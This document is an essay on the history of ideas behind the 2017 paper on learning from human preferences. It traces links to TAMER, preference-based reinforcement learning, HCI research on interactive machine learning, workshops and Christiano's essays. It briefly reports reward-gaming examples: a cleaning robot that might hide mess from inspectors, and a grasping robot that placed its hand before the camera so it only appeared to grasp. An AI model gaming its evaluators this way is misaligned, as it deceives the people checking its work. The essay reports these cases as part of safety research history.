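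Christiano and colleagues say that the algorithms in this work are less similar to their own. They object that COACH and the limb controller learn only during episodes in which the trainer gives feedback, which looks infeasible when an agent needs thousands of hours of experience. This objection doesn't apply to TAMER, because it learns a reward function. Their only comment on TAMER is that the settings were much simpler and the agent could learn the desired policy relatively quickly.

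In the NeurIPS version, Christiano and colleagues leave out COACH and mention the limb controller only in the list of ten citations. They give TAMER its own sentence and note three differences from their method. TAMER learns from ratings rather than comparisons, the person watches the agent as it behaves, and its tasks let an agent learn the desired policy orders of magnitude faster.

The ratings and the live watching both concern how a person and a system interact, which HCI researchers study, so the group had paid attention to how TAMER collects feedback as well as how it uses it. But people usually spell out how their work differs from another when they expect readers to confuse the two. The sentence is therefore good evidence that Christiano and colleagues considered TAMER closely related to their work by the end of 2017, and weaker evidence that they had started from it. They write that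 their algorithm "follows" Akrour's approach, whereas TAMER "also" learns a reward function, and they could have written "also" even if they had come across TAMER after finishing their own system.

The NeurIPS version also drops the 2009 TAMER paper and cites TAMER through Knox's doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), and the IUI paper. Both go beyond the 2009 agent, which takes the action with the highest predicted approval. In the thesis, Knox examined what happens when an agent also considers the human reward it expects later, with different amounts of discounting (giving less weight to later reward). The IUI paper reports user studies of agents that plan ahead in this way. These agents are considerably closer to the 2017 method than the original TAMER agent was, because they learn a model of human reward and then pursue the predicted reward over time. The IUI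 paper, which comes from an HCI conference, may therefore be the most relevant of the five references on human reward.

Knox found that planning ahead by adding up future approval caused trouble. Trainers tend to give more approval than disapproval, so an agent may gain more approval by repeating a well-liked loop of actions than by finishing its task. Knox's thesis calls this the "positive circuits" problem. In the IUI paper, Knox and Stone found that generally positive reward could cause problems even in tasks with no end point, when the agent updated its estimates for nearby states more often than for distant ones.

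Two features of the 2017 method bear on the same difficulty. Comparisons fix only the differences between rewards, so a rater can't be too generous overall, and Christiano and colleagues shifted the reward model's outputs to average zero. They also kept episodes from ending early when, for example, a robot fell over. But they gave other reasons for these choices. They shifted the rewards because comparisons leave the zero point undetermined, and they removed early endings because an ending can reveal the task to the agent. They didn't cite Knox here, though this would have been a natural place to do so if his findings had guided them.

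### What the reviewers compared it with

NeurIPS published its three reviews of the paper by Christiano and colleagues, which give some idea of what earlier work other researchers thought it built on. One reviewer wrote that the paper implements existing systems for learning from human preferences in much higher-dimensional problems, and called the extension trivial. Another hesitated to accept it because it was too close to earlier preference-based reinforcement learning, "such as Wirth '16". The third was more enthusiastic and expected the paper to get a lot of attention. None mentioned TAMER, interactive machine learning or human-computer interaction.

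The enthusiastic reviewer raised a question that had occupied Knox and Stone. The reviewer suspected that people's preferences reflect something more like value, meaning how promising a situation is for the future, than reward for what is happening now. TAMER rests on a similar assumption about its trainers. The reviewer didn't cite TAMER, which suggests either that the idea was fairly easy to come by or that the reviewer didn't think it needed a source. Three people reviewing for a machine learning conference would probably think of machine learning papers first, so the absence of HCI from their reviews is weaker evidence than their agreement about PbRL.

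The reviews may also explain one of the citations. The arXiv version cites the 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues only in the run of ten, but the NeurIPS version cites it again, as work on the general problem of learning from preferences. The reviewer who brought up Wirth was also unconvinced by Christiano and colleagues' explanation of why synthetic answers sometimes worked better than the true reward, and the NeurIPS version adds two more possible explanations. The group seem to have revised the paper to meet both complaints. If so, they added the second citation of Wirth because a reviewer asked how their work differed, and it isn't evidence of how the algorithm came about.

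### One generation back

Even if Christiano and colleagues took nothing directly from HCI research on IML, that research could have influenced them through the papers they relied on. The obvious one to check is Knox and Stone's 2009 TAMER paper, which lists 18 references. Five are about agents that learn from human reward, three about agents that take advice, and two about learning from demonstration. Six are about reinforcement learning or programs that play Tetris, and the other two are works of psychology. None comes from CHI, UIST or IUI. The closest to HCI is probably a 2002 computer graphics conference paper by Bruce Blumberg and colleagues on training a simulated dog.

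Crayons was six years old by then, and "interactive machine learning" had been appearing in paper titles for nine years. Knox and Stone could have cited this work, and they shared its aim of letting people without technical training teach a computer, but they don't seem to have thought it relevant. They looked instead at work on agents, which they judged by the standards of reinforcement learning. They complained, among other things, that nobody had used an explicit measure of performance to evaluate earlier work on training robotic and simulated dogs.

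TAMER's closest predecessors are Thomaz and Breazeal's simulated cook and Isbell and colleagues' Cobot. The cook is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent whose reward at each step is the sum of the person's signal and a reward from the environment. Cobot also treats people's signals as reward in a standard reinforcement learning system. Knox and Stone say that neither agent explicitly learns a model of the person's signals, and they present learning such a model as what distinguishes TAMER.

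The learned model is also the part of TAMER that most resembles the 2017 reward model. Citations can be traced from Christiano and colleagues to TAMER and on to Thomaz and Isbell, but according to Knox and Stone, the learned model originated with TAMER.

The 2017 method is closer to the older systems than to TAMER in how it uses reward. Its agents try to maximise total reward over time, as the cook does, while a TAMER agent looks only at the next predicted signal. I doubt that the 2017 algorithm came from combining TAMER's learned model with the cook's way of using reward, though it could be described that way. Maximising total reward over time is what reinforcement learning does, so Christiano and colleagues could have got that part from anywhere.

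Cobot did influence one decision in TAMER's design. Knox and Stone cite it as evidence that a person's standards change during training. They expected a trainer to demand more as the agent improves, and so to give the same behaviour less approval later. They therefore wanted a learning algorithm that could adapt to these changing standards and update after each signal.

There is no sign that the 2017 method inherited it. On the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new answers got enough weight, but they didn't connect this with raters becoming stricter. Growing strictness affects comparisons less than ratings, since a rater can judge both clips more harshly and still prefer the same one.

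The research around the cook raised a broader doubt about whether the reward people give is compatible with the reward algorithms expect. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested this by studying people teaching a simulated robot. Knox and Stone shared the doubt, arguing that human and environmental rewards contain different information and that an agent should treat them differently. They referred to *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) for the full argument. This is the strongest connection between TAMER and research on human teachers, and it belongs to the HCI tradition only in the broad sense.

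Much like Christiano and colleagues eight years later, Knox and Stone drew on psychology for facts about people in general. Their idea of shaping, or training by rewarding closer and closer approximations of the desired behaviour, comes from research on animal learning. They based their assumption that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds on William Hockley's 1984 study of response times.

Of the influences that Akrour and Wilson acknowledged in their PbRL papers, the closest to HCI is one of Akrour's, the visual-rendering system by Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh. Christiano and colleagues also cite a later paper by Brochu and de Freitas, in the same parenthesis as Picbreeder. Brochu's research therefore reached the 2017 paper both directly and through Akrour, and the indirect route probably mattered more. None of these influences traces back to Crayons or similar tools.

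### What a missing citation can show

Fails and Olsen, Amershi and colleagues, Thomaz and Breazeal, and Isbell and colleagues are missing from the 2017 paper's 45 references. So are Ware and colleagues' work on building classifiers and Takagi's survey of interactive evolution. The paper itself contains several reasons to be cautious about concluding from these omissions that none of them had any influence.

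The 2017 paper also doesn't cite Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook. This doesn't suggest that Christiano and colleagues owed nothing to the book or its ideas, because researchers often leave out the source of something that everyone in their field already knows. Knox and Stone did cite the textbook, in a paper with fewer than half as many references, so the practice varies between groups.

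Space also affects what a paper cites. The main text of the NeurIPS version mentions 41 of the 45 works. It omits COACH, the 2009 TAMER paper, Elo's book and a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot work together to maximise the person's reward. Christiano and colleagues had discussed COACH on arXiv, but someone who had only the NeurIPS version might think they didn't know about it.

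They also did not try to cover all work on human feedback, even within machine learning. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, including Isbell and Thomaz, presented *Policy Shaping* (2013), on combining human feedback with reinforcement learning, at NeurIPS itself. The 2017 paper doesn't cite it either, so the absence of Isbell's and Thomaz's earlier papers may not reflect a divide between machine learning and HCI. Researchers also tend to cite the source they used directly and leave out the earlier work behind it. The 2009 TAMER paper describes the cook and Cobot, so anyone who read it could have learned something from them without citing them.

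For these reasons, the missing citations to Thomaz and Isbell are weak evidence against their influence. Crayons is different because no such intermediary is visible. Knox and Stone's 2009 paper doesn't cite it, and Akrour and Wilson don't name it among the sources of their methods. If it influenced the 2017 algorithm, it must have been by another route, such as later work by Knox, conversation, or ideas that had become widely known.

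In the introduction to the arXiv version of the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues list four things they want from a solution, one of which is that it "allows agents to be taught by non-expert users". They cite nobody for this, and the NeurIPS version omits the list. HCI researchers had been pursuing the same goal since before Crayons, and Knox's thesis opens with it. By 2017 it was familiar enough that a researcher could adopt it without having a particular source in mind, and a bibliography can't show where such an idea came from.

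## Shared researchers, institutions and workshops

Researchers also pick up ideas from colleagues, and those ideas may never appear in a reference list. The clearest personal link between learning from human reward and HCI is Bradley Knox, who designed TAMER with Peter Stone and later worked with HCI researchers.

### Knox and the 2014 article

Knox earned an undergraduate degree in psychology at Texas A&M University before his doctorate in computer science. In 2013, he ran a workshop on interactive machine learning at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI) with Saleema Amershi, Maya Cakmak, Todd Kulesza and Tessa Lau. He then wrote "Power to the People", a 2014 article on the role of users in interactive machine learning, with Amershi, Cakmak and Kulesza.

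The four came from different fields. Amershi, at Microsoft Research, studied how people use machine learning systems. Cakmak was a roboticist at the University of Washington who had published with Andrea Thomaz. Kulesza was a doctoral student at Oregon State University who worked on software that end users can adjust themselves.

Amershi and colleagues drew on Crayons, the Wekinator and CueFlik from HCI. People train CueFlik to recognise a type of image. They trained better classifiers when it showed them only the best and worst matches instead of every image in ranked order. They did better again when Amershi and others added an undo function and a history of earlier versions.

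Machine learning researchers often use active learning, in which the program chooses which examples a person labels. When Cakmak, Crystal Chao and Thomaz tried this with people teaching a robot, the teachers found the constant questions annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching. They preferred a version in which the robot asked questions only when invited, and it learned just as fast.

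Research on learning from human reward produced evidence about what people mean when they reward an agent. Thomaz and Breazeal told the people training their simulated cook that they couldn't direct its actions. The trainers tried to anyway, by rewarding objects they wanted it to pick up next. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the agent to accept this kind of guidance, it learned significantly better.

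Amershi and colleagues used these cases to argue that researchers should test learning systems with the people who will use them. The 2017 experiments only partly fit this advice. Christiano and colleagues used an algorithm to put hundreds or thousands of questions to each task's raters, an arrangement similar to the one that annoyed Cakmak's teachers. But their raters were mostly paid contractors, and Amershi and colleagues acknowledged that active learning had worked well with people paid to label examples over long periods.

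They also contrasted two ways of handling human error. Machine learning researchers often build algorithms that tolerate it, while HCI researchers often change the interaction so that people make fewer errors. The 2017 method does both. It tolerates error by assuming that 10% of answers are random, and it reduces error by asking for comparisons, which people give more consistently than scores. Christiano and colleagues were therefore thinking about raters somewhat as an HCI researcher would, though anyone who had tried to score clips might also have chosen comparisons.

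The 2014 article also suggests that the fields had little contact. It cites no work on PbRL, although Akrour's first paper had appeared three years earlier. Amershi and her three colleagues warned that different fields used different names for parts of the same process, which made researchers less aware of each other's progress and could lead to duplicate work. The four, who had an unusually wide view of the subject, called for more collaboration between HCI and machine learning.

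Knox's work with HCI researchers came too late to influence TAMER, but it could have influenced the 2013 IUI paper that Christiano and colleagues cite. Amershi and colleagues say that the algorithm in that paper came out of several rounds of user studies. This method is familiar in HCI, but Knox may not have learned it there, since he was already studying trainers in 2008.

Stone was also one of Charles Isbell's co-authors on a 2006 article about Cobot, an older connection that probably matters more for TAMER. Cobot probably influenced TAMER partly through his own experience. But the article appeared in a journal on autonomous agents, and the connection belongs to the HCI tradition only in the broad sense.

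### The 2017 authors' own publications

If one of the six 2017 authors had done HCI research on the subject, that person would have linked the two fields directly. The six cite three works that one or more of them co-wrote. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Shane Legg co-wrote a 2015 article in *Nature* on learning to play Atari games, and Jan Leike co-wrote a paper for a 2016 workshop on IML.

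None of the three self-cited papers appeared at an HCI conference or in an HCI journal. The group probably had no HCI work of its own on training agents from human judgments, since a paper on that subject would be an obvious place to cite it. The self-citations don't show whether any of the researchers had published in HCI on other subjects. Leike's workshop paper is the most useful here, because the workshop's organizers wanted to bring IML, reinforcement learning and HCI together.

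### Two workshops in 2016

The workshop had a predecessor in New York that July, at IJCAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence. IJCAI's *25th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists Kaushik Subramanian, Heni Ben Amor, Isbell and Thomaz as its organizers and Cakmak as an invited speaker. The workshop's page, *Interactive Machine Learning*, lists HCI among the fields the organizers hoped to connect, and its *Call for Papers* invited work on both preference learning and reinforcement learning with human interaction.

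The workshop's *Accepted Papers* lists 13 papers, most of them about robots or other agents. Six of the seven researchers who later introduced COACH contributed a study of how non-experts plan lessons for a learning program. Only Martin Längkvist and colleagues' paper on labelling images interactively sounds much like Crayons.

Subramanian and Isbell then joined 17 other researchers to organize a workshop at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December 2016, six months before the 2017 preprint. In early September, Subramanian (2016, *CfP*) had invited papers for the "Future of Interactive Learning Machines" (FILM), but the conference listed the workshop as "The Future of Interactive Machine Learning".

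The NIPS workshop *The Future of Interactive Machine Learning* was meant to bring together IML, reinforcement learning, HCI, robotics, cognitive psychology and the social sciences. But its organizers defined IML as the study of how intelligent agents solve a task together, often one that needs a sequence of decisions. This definition fits TAMER much better than Crayons. By 2016 some researchers were using the term mainly for work on agents, so its use at NIPS doesn't show that the HCI research on classifiers was also represented there.

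The second call for papers, *2nd CfP* (Subramanian, 2016), gives a similar impression. After describing the main topics, the organizers said they would "also" welcome submissions from psychology, social science and HCI. They seem to have expected most papers to come from outside HCI.

The programme NIPS (2016) published two days before the event lists six invited speakers: Michael Mozer, Matthew Taylor, Olivier Pietquin, Todd Gureckis, Aude Billard and Emma Brunskill. It also lists 22 papers, four as full talks and 18 as posters with short introductions. One talk was about robots that choose behaviours to help people understand the robots' reward functions. Another was about using human input to guide a program's search for good moves in Pac-Man.

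HCI in the narrow sense had a small place in the programme. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research co-wrote a talk on having people help find faults in an automatic image-captioning system. Six years earlier he had co-written a CHI paper on ManiMatrix, a tool that lets people click on a table of a classifier's mistakes to show which kinds they most want it to avoid. One poster was about steering a neural network through a live visual display, which is also fairly close to Crayons.

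Amershi was scheduled to speak in Barcelona on the same day, but at a workshop on interpretable machine learning in another hotel. Her topic was the tools Microsoft's Machine Teaching Group was developing to help people build models. HCI would have been better represented at FILM if she had spoken there.

Many of the people in the FILM programme had some connection with the 2017 paper.

| People | Role at FILM | Connection with the 2017 paper |
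|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-wrote a paper | Author |
| Owain Evans | Co-wrote two papers, one with Leike | Read a draft; co-wrote a cited work |
| David Krueger and John Salvatier | Co-wrote the paper with Leike | Co-wrote a cited work |
| Olivier Pietquin | Invited speaker | Read a draft; co-wrote two cited works |
| Matthew Taylor | Organizer and invited speaker | Co-wrote the cited COACH paper |
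| Mark Ho, Robert Loftin and Michael Littman | Organizers | Co-wrote the cited COACH paper |
| Layla El Asri | Organizer | Co-wrote a cited work with Pietquin |
| Patrick Pilarski | Organizer | Co-wrote the cited paper on an artificial limb |
| Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan | Co-wrote a talk | Co-wrote the cited paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |

The overlap is large for a one-day workshop, and it shows that Christiano and colleagues were familiar with work by people who called their field interactive machine learning. But almost all of it comes from reinforcement learning and robotics. They do not cite Horvitz or Isbell.

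### Leike's paper

Leike's FILM paper, *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), dealt with the cost of asking a person for feedback. At each step, an agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay a fixed cost c to see its reward. It tries to maximise total reward minus total payments. In a clinical trial, for instance, the reward might depend on a patient's condition, which doctors can measure only with an expensive test.

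In the simplest version, the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards. The best plan is to pay for a while and then stop for good, because information is worth less when there are fewer choices left to make. To decide when to stop, Krueger and colleagues had the agent estimate m, the number of paid observations it would take for the second-best option to look as good as the best. The agent keeps paying while

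c × m < α × (the reward it expects to lose by settling on the best option now),

where α is a constant that the researchers set. If c is 2, m is 10 and α is 1, the agent pays only if it expects settling now to lose it more than 20 units of reward.

They also studied agents that move through a series of states. If every route passes through a certain state, learning its reward can't help the agent choose a route, so requesting that information is a waste. Methods based on this idea did better in an environment with many unavoidable states but worse in another. All the tests were small simulations with no human teachers, and Krueger and colleagues warned against treating them as a rigorous evaluation.

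The 2017 algorithm took little from the FILM paper. Christiano and colleagues cite it once, alongside Akrour's paper, for a method of choosing questions that they left to future work. The FILM paper doesn't use comparisons between clips or train a neural network to predict a person's judgments.

In discussing earlier work, Krueger and colleagues wrote that TAMER had "a similar motivation" to theirs. They also pointed out that TAMER's signals typically reflect an action's later consequences, while their own agent's rewards don't. TAMER differs from the 2017 method in the same way.

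The available version of the paper dates from 2020, but it cites nothing later than 2016 and still lists Leike at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The text is probably close to what he and his co-authors submitted to FILM, where final versions were due on 11 November 2016. If so, at least one of the 2017 authors knew about TAMER, and how it differs from learning a reward, seven months before the preprint. The group is then very unlikely to have discovered TAMER only while writing their discussion of earlier work.

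The 2017 paper also cites four of the FILM paper's 20 references: the 2009 TAMER paper, Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz's survey of PbRL, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning, and the 2014 robotics paper by Christian Daniel and colleagues. Leike may well have brought some of these to the project. None of the 20 comes from CHI, UIST or IUI, so the FILM paper, though written for an IML workshop, did not draw on the HCI work that had made the term familiar.

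### Two readers of the draft

Owain Evans worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Leike had also been based. Christiano and colleagues thank Evans for reading a draft. In his slides *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, posted in January 2017, Evans listed three ways to specify what an agent should do: a programmer can write the reward function, the agent can learn from demonstrations, or a person can provide rewards while the agent acts. He gave TAMER as an example of the last, and named Leike, then at both DeepMind and Oxford, as a collaborator.

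The list doesn't include comparisons, even though the talk's title includes "human preferences". The list is good evidence that people close to the project were thinking about TAMER, but it doesn't help explain why the project used pairs of clips.

Evans also described a way to stop an agent from taking catastrophic actions while it learns. At first a person watches and blocks dangerous actions. A classifier learns from these decisions which actions to block, and then takes over from the person. The 2017 reward model likewise learns from a person's judgments and then makes most of them itself. But Evans and Leike were already working together, so either could have got the idea from the other, or they could have developed it together.

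Pietquin also read a draft. Subramanian's October call did not list him among the speakers, but the final FILM programme gave him 40 minutes, just before the short presentations that included Leike's paper. NeurIPS's *Invited Talk* (2016) confirms the talk but has no title or abstract, so we can't tell whether he discussed human feedback. He and Bilal Piot, who also read the draft, had co-written two works that the 2017 paper cites. One is about inferring a reward function from scores given to an agent's behaviour, which is close to the problem in the 2017 paper.

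Pietquin and Evans are two of the nine people thanked for reading drafts, which they could do only after much of the work existed. They may have talked to the group earlier, but the acknowledgement doesn't show that. The nine don't include Knox, Stone, Thomaz, Isbell or anyone else who wrote the 2014 article.

### Whether the workshop came early enough

FILM could have prompted the 2017 project only if the project began after it. Christiano and colleagues don't give a starting date, and it isn't clear whether six months would have been enough for the work. An Atari agent took about a day to train and needed about five hours of human feedback. The final experiments could have been done in a few months, but the researchers would also have needed time to develop the method and arrange a collaboration between two companies.

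There is no record of a conversation in Barcelona that influenced the project, though one could still have changed a detail or led someone to a useful paper even if the project was already under way by December. The programme doesn't show that Leike was there, since any of his three co-authors could have presented their poster.

Leike didn't need the FILM workshop to learn about TAMER, because he and his co-authors had to write their paper before it met, and he didn't need it to meet Evans. Their shared employer and joint research better explain how ideas passed between them than one day at a conference. This contact came through people interested in AI safety and reinforcement learning, and Christiano's earlier writings are a better place to look for the project's origins than the FILM programme.

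### Oregon State University

Oregon State is a useful test of how much institutions matter, because two groups there published relevant work in 2012. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published their PbRL method, and Kulesza and his supervisor Margaret Burnett published a CHI paper with Simone Stumpf and Irwin Kwan on how people adjust a music recommender. Kulesza's group gave participants a 15-minute lesson on how the recommender worked, and those who learned more about it while using it were more satisfied with its choices.

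Burnett's group wanted people to be able to inspect and change a learning system's reasoning. In a study with paper mock-ups, participants trying to correct an email classifier made about 500 suggestions, including new features and changes to the importance of existing ones. In a later system, users could ask why the classifier had put a message in a certain category and then adjust the weights of individual words. Most users made the classifier more accurate, though all had some difficulty. By contrast, Wilson's simulated expert could only choose between two runs.

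The papers contain no evidence that the two groups worked together. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli thanked only their funder, the US Office of Naval Research, and their 17 references include no work from Burnett's group and nothing from CHI, UIST or IUI. Amershi and colleagues cite three papers from Burnett's group, none of them co-written by Wilson, Fern or Tadepalli. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli may still have talked to Burnett or her students, but they could have developed their PbRL method without doing so.

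The university had people who could have connected the groups. Thomas Dietterich, a well-known machine learning researcher there, co-authored the email study. W. K. Wong, a co-author of the later system, is almost certainly the Weng-Keen Wong who helped organize FILM. He is probably the most direct personal link between HCI research on classifiers and the workshop where Leike had a paper, but that link does not include the PbRL authors whose way of asking for feedback the 2017 method followed.

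Fern did take an interest in what people can contribute to machine learning. IJCAI (2016) announced him as an invited speaker at the workshop "Human is More Than a Labeler", held in New York the day after Subramanian's IML workshop. His paper with Wilson and Tadepalli had appeared four years earlier, so nothing he learned there could have affected the method that Christiano and colleagues took from that paper.

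## What the 2017 authors wrote about the idea's origin

More than a year before the 2017 paper, Paul Christiano seems to have described its central idea in an online essay. He suggested training a model to predict people's judgments and using its predictions to train a second system, with both learning at the same time. He treated this as a fairly obvious way to save people's time, and he named no work on human reward, PbRL or IML as the idea's source.

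### An evaluator trained in parallel

The essay is *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital. Christiano's example is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Developers usually train such a program to reproduce answers that people have written. Christiano objected that this method treats every other answer as worthless, and that the program can't learn to do better than its teachers or to admit ignorance when a person would know the answer. People could instead score the program's own answers, but those scores would be little help in training another program, and as a program improves, it gives new answers that need new scores.

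His first remedy was to train an evaluator to predict people's ratings, and to train the question-answering program against the evaluator in parallel. The evaluator is essentially the 2017 reward model. He also proposed active learning, so that people would spend their time on the most informative cases.

Christiano left open whether the evaluator should score each answer or judge which of several was better, though he saw an advantage in comparisons. Suppose a rater gives an early answer 8 out of 10 because it is at least grammatical, then gives the same answer a 4 once every answer is grammatical. An evaluator that predicts scores has to unlearn the 8, but the rater still thinks a correct answer is better than a merely grammatical one. Christiano thought people might want their standards to rise in this way, and that scores would then need continuous adjustment.

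Knox and Stone had expected the same of TAMER's trainers, but anyone who thinks for long about scoring a learner is likely to notice the problem. The main reason for using comparisons in 2017 was also a different one, that people give them more consistently than scores.

"Efficient feedback" was probably online by February 2016, sixteen months before the 2017 preprint. The Arbital copy has no date, but the index page for Christiano's essays, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, gives 2 February 2016 as its last update and counts 41 essays. Christiano's list on a mirror of the site has 41 titles, including "Efficient feedback" but not "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning", which he wrote that May. However, the list may have changed after February, because a website can add entries to such a list without recording an edit to the page.

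If the date is right, the essay is also about nine months older than the workshop paper in which Jan Leike and his co-authors discussed TAMER, so Christiano can't have got the evaluator from that paper. Leike's knowledge of TAMER could still have affected how the group built the 2017 system.

*Efficient feedback* cites only one work by name, a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell, for the point that a program imitating a person may have to ask her about situations that its own behaviour leads to. Christiano called active learning and semi-supervised learning (which combines labelled with unlabelled data) standard topics in machine learning, but he didn't say this of the evaluator. He called the evaluator "very straightforward" but suspected that making it work well would be hard. TAMER was about seven years old by then, and Akrour's first paper on PbRL was more than four years old. Christiano either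 didn't know this work or didn't think of it as the same thing.

Christiano also wanted researchers to try different kinds of feedback and find out which worked best, instead of assuming a fixed form of question. He listed this among the ways research on AI control might differ from traditional work on active and semi-supervised learning. HCI and robotics researchers had already been comparing kinds of feedback. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, for instance, had compared several ways for a robot to ask its teacher questions. Christiano was comparing his proposal only with machine learning, but someone who knew those studies would probably have mentioned them here.

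In another essay, *Reward engineering* on Arbital, he summarized the proposal as training a learner to predict human judgments, then using the predictions in place of real feedback. He compared this with other methods in which a learned system supplies the training signal, such as generative adversarial models, where one network learns to produce samples that another can't distinguish from real data. None of his comparisons involves a human teacher. He credited the term "reward engineering" to Daniel Dewey, who had written about reinforcement learning and AI safety.

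### A plan for the experiments

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, came close to describing the 2017 experiments. Dario Amodei was then at Google Brain, and Christiano, a co-author, was at the University of California, Berkeley. One of the paper's five problems was "scalable oversight", or how to train a system on a goal that people can check only occasionally. The designers of an office-cleaning robot might want it to satisfy a user who spends hours inspecting the result, but they can't get such an inspection after every attempt. If they check only for visible dirt, which is quicker, the robot could learn to hide the mess.

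Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and said their discussion "draws heavily" on an informal essay by one of the group. The agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but the researchers judge it on all of them. One solution is to train a model on the rewards the agent sees and use it to estimate the rest. The agent could also ask to see the rewards that would teach it most.

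They suggested starting with a simple task such as balancing a pole, with rewards for only a random 10% of episodes, and then moving on to Atari games. The next step would be a task with a more complex reward, which a person might provide directly, and they thought robot locomotion was a natural candidate. A year later, Christiano and his co-authors used Atari games and simulated robots.

| Part of the 2017 method | Christiano's essay | The June 2016 paper |
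|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | An evaluator that predicts ratings | A model that predicts reward |
| Feedback during training | The evaluator and the system learn in parallel | A warning about reward models fixed in advance |
| Active queries | Proposed | Proposed |
| Comparisons | One of two options | Absent |
| Short clips | Absent | Absent; rewards cover a step or an episode |
| Atari and robot tasks | Absent; the example is question answering | Proposed |

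Amodei and colleagues cited only one paper on learning a reward model from human feedback, the 2014 robotics paper by Christian Daniel and colleagues. It is the earliest work of this kind that Christiano demonstrably knew about, though he may have read it after writing "Efficient feedback". Amodei and colleagues also thought the approach was feasible because many reinforcement learning algorithms already fit something close to a reward predictor.

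Their 170 references include neither TAMER nor HCI research on interactive learning. One is a survey of transfer learning by Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone, so at least one of the group knew some of Stone's work.

The list also contains no PbRL papers, yet a year later the group openly followed the PbRL work of Akrour and Wilson. This makes it harder to argue from the missing HCI references that TAMER was not a source, because the same argument would rule out PbRL.

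Most likely, Christiano had the general scheme first, and the group turned to PbRL when they began to build it. The table fits this fairly well, since the early writings already contain the learned model and active queries but not short clips, and include comparisons only as a possibility. Clips and comparisons are also the parts with the clearest precedents in PbRL. Amodei and colleagues may instead have known the PbRL papers and left them out. They called their treatment of some problems exploratory, including scalable oversight to a lesser extent, but said this was because less earlier work existed. If they believed this, they either hadn't found the PbRL papers or didn't yet see their relevance.

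### What they wanted feedback for

Fails and Olsen built Crayons so that designers wouldn't have to learn image processing, while Christiano was interested in keeping control of AI systems as they became more capable. In *Efficient feedback*, he wrote that training methods with more human interaction tend to be better for control, and that the cost of this interaction was already holding back research. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, also on Arbital, he argued for approaching control through reinforcement learning. He was willing to assume that people could train systems on tasks where they could give feedback on performance, but he wasn't willing to assume much about how the systems worked inside.

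Christiano's slides from January 2017 presented feedback as part of a larger scheme. In the first step, an expert trains a weak agent by demonstration, feedback or inverse reinforcement learning. The expert and agent then work together and take longer to think so that they can find better decisions, and the process repeats. The scheme works only if the expert and agent together, given enough time, can outperform the agent they are training. Christiano still described the work in similar terms in 2023, when critics argued online that RLHF had sped up dangerous AI. He said he had expected follow-up methods, such as debate between AI systems, to start working with smaller models than they did.

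Teaching by non-experts is prominent in the 2017 announcements, though "Efficient feedback" doesn't state it as an aim. In DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the method let "humans with no technical experience" teach a system a complex goal. They presented this as a contribution to safety and pointed readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for background. The group could have taken the aim of teaching by non-experts from TAMER, or adopted it simply because contractors were going to give most of the feedback.

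OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) makes an argument for its method much like the one for Crayons. The researchers had spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip. Human feedback took less than an hour and produced a more elegant flip. The comparison covered only one behaviour, and OpenAI's own researchers both wrote the reward function and gave the feedback.

OpenAI also described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. The problem was obvious from the video, and they didn't need to have read any HCI to fix it, though an HCI researcher would probably have done something similar because the problem was what the raters could see.

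Amodei came closest to describing his work in HCI's terms. In a July interview, Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), he said he was "thinking about AI in a more interaction and human-centered way". He was explaining why safety research needn't slow AI down, and he didn't connect the remark to HCI research.

### How the collaboration began

Amodei told Wiblin that he had joined OpenAI in about July 2016 and that its safety team then consisted of himself and Christiano. They had already written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* together, so the OpenAI half of the project probably grew out of that partnership. The two labs had also been in touch by then. In that paper, Amodei and colleagues thanked Shane Legg of DeepMind, who would co-write the 2017 paper, for detailed comments. They also thanked David Krueger, who wrote the later workshop paper with Leike.

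The three authors whose backgrounds are easiest to trace had not trained in human-computer interaction. Amodei's doctorate was in physics. Christiano's was in learning theory, according to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety. 80,000 Hours reports that Leike studied under Marcus Hutter, a machine learning researcher, and then held a short postdoctoral post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

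In Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), Leike said that DeepMind had just started working with OpenAI on technical safety. He didn't say who had proposed the project or what they had been reading. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Dario Amodei mentioned the 2017 paper and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as earlier work by people who went on to found the AI company Anthropic. He said they had long known each other and the arguments about AI safety. Legg and Tom Brown may be able to say more about how the collaboration started, but no account by either has come to light.

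### How much the omissions prove

Leike also told Wiblin and Harris that the 2017 work was a small step in a direction that "wasn't explored very much before". He didn't mention TAMER, but he knew of it, having co-written a discussion of it in 2016. He was talking to a general audience about how much remained to be done and had no reason to go through the literature.

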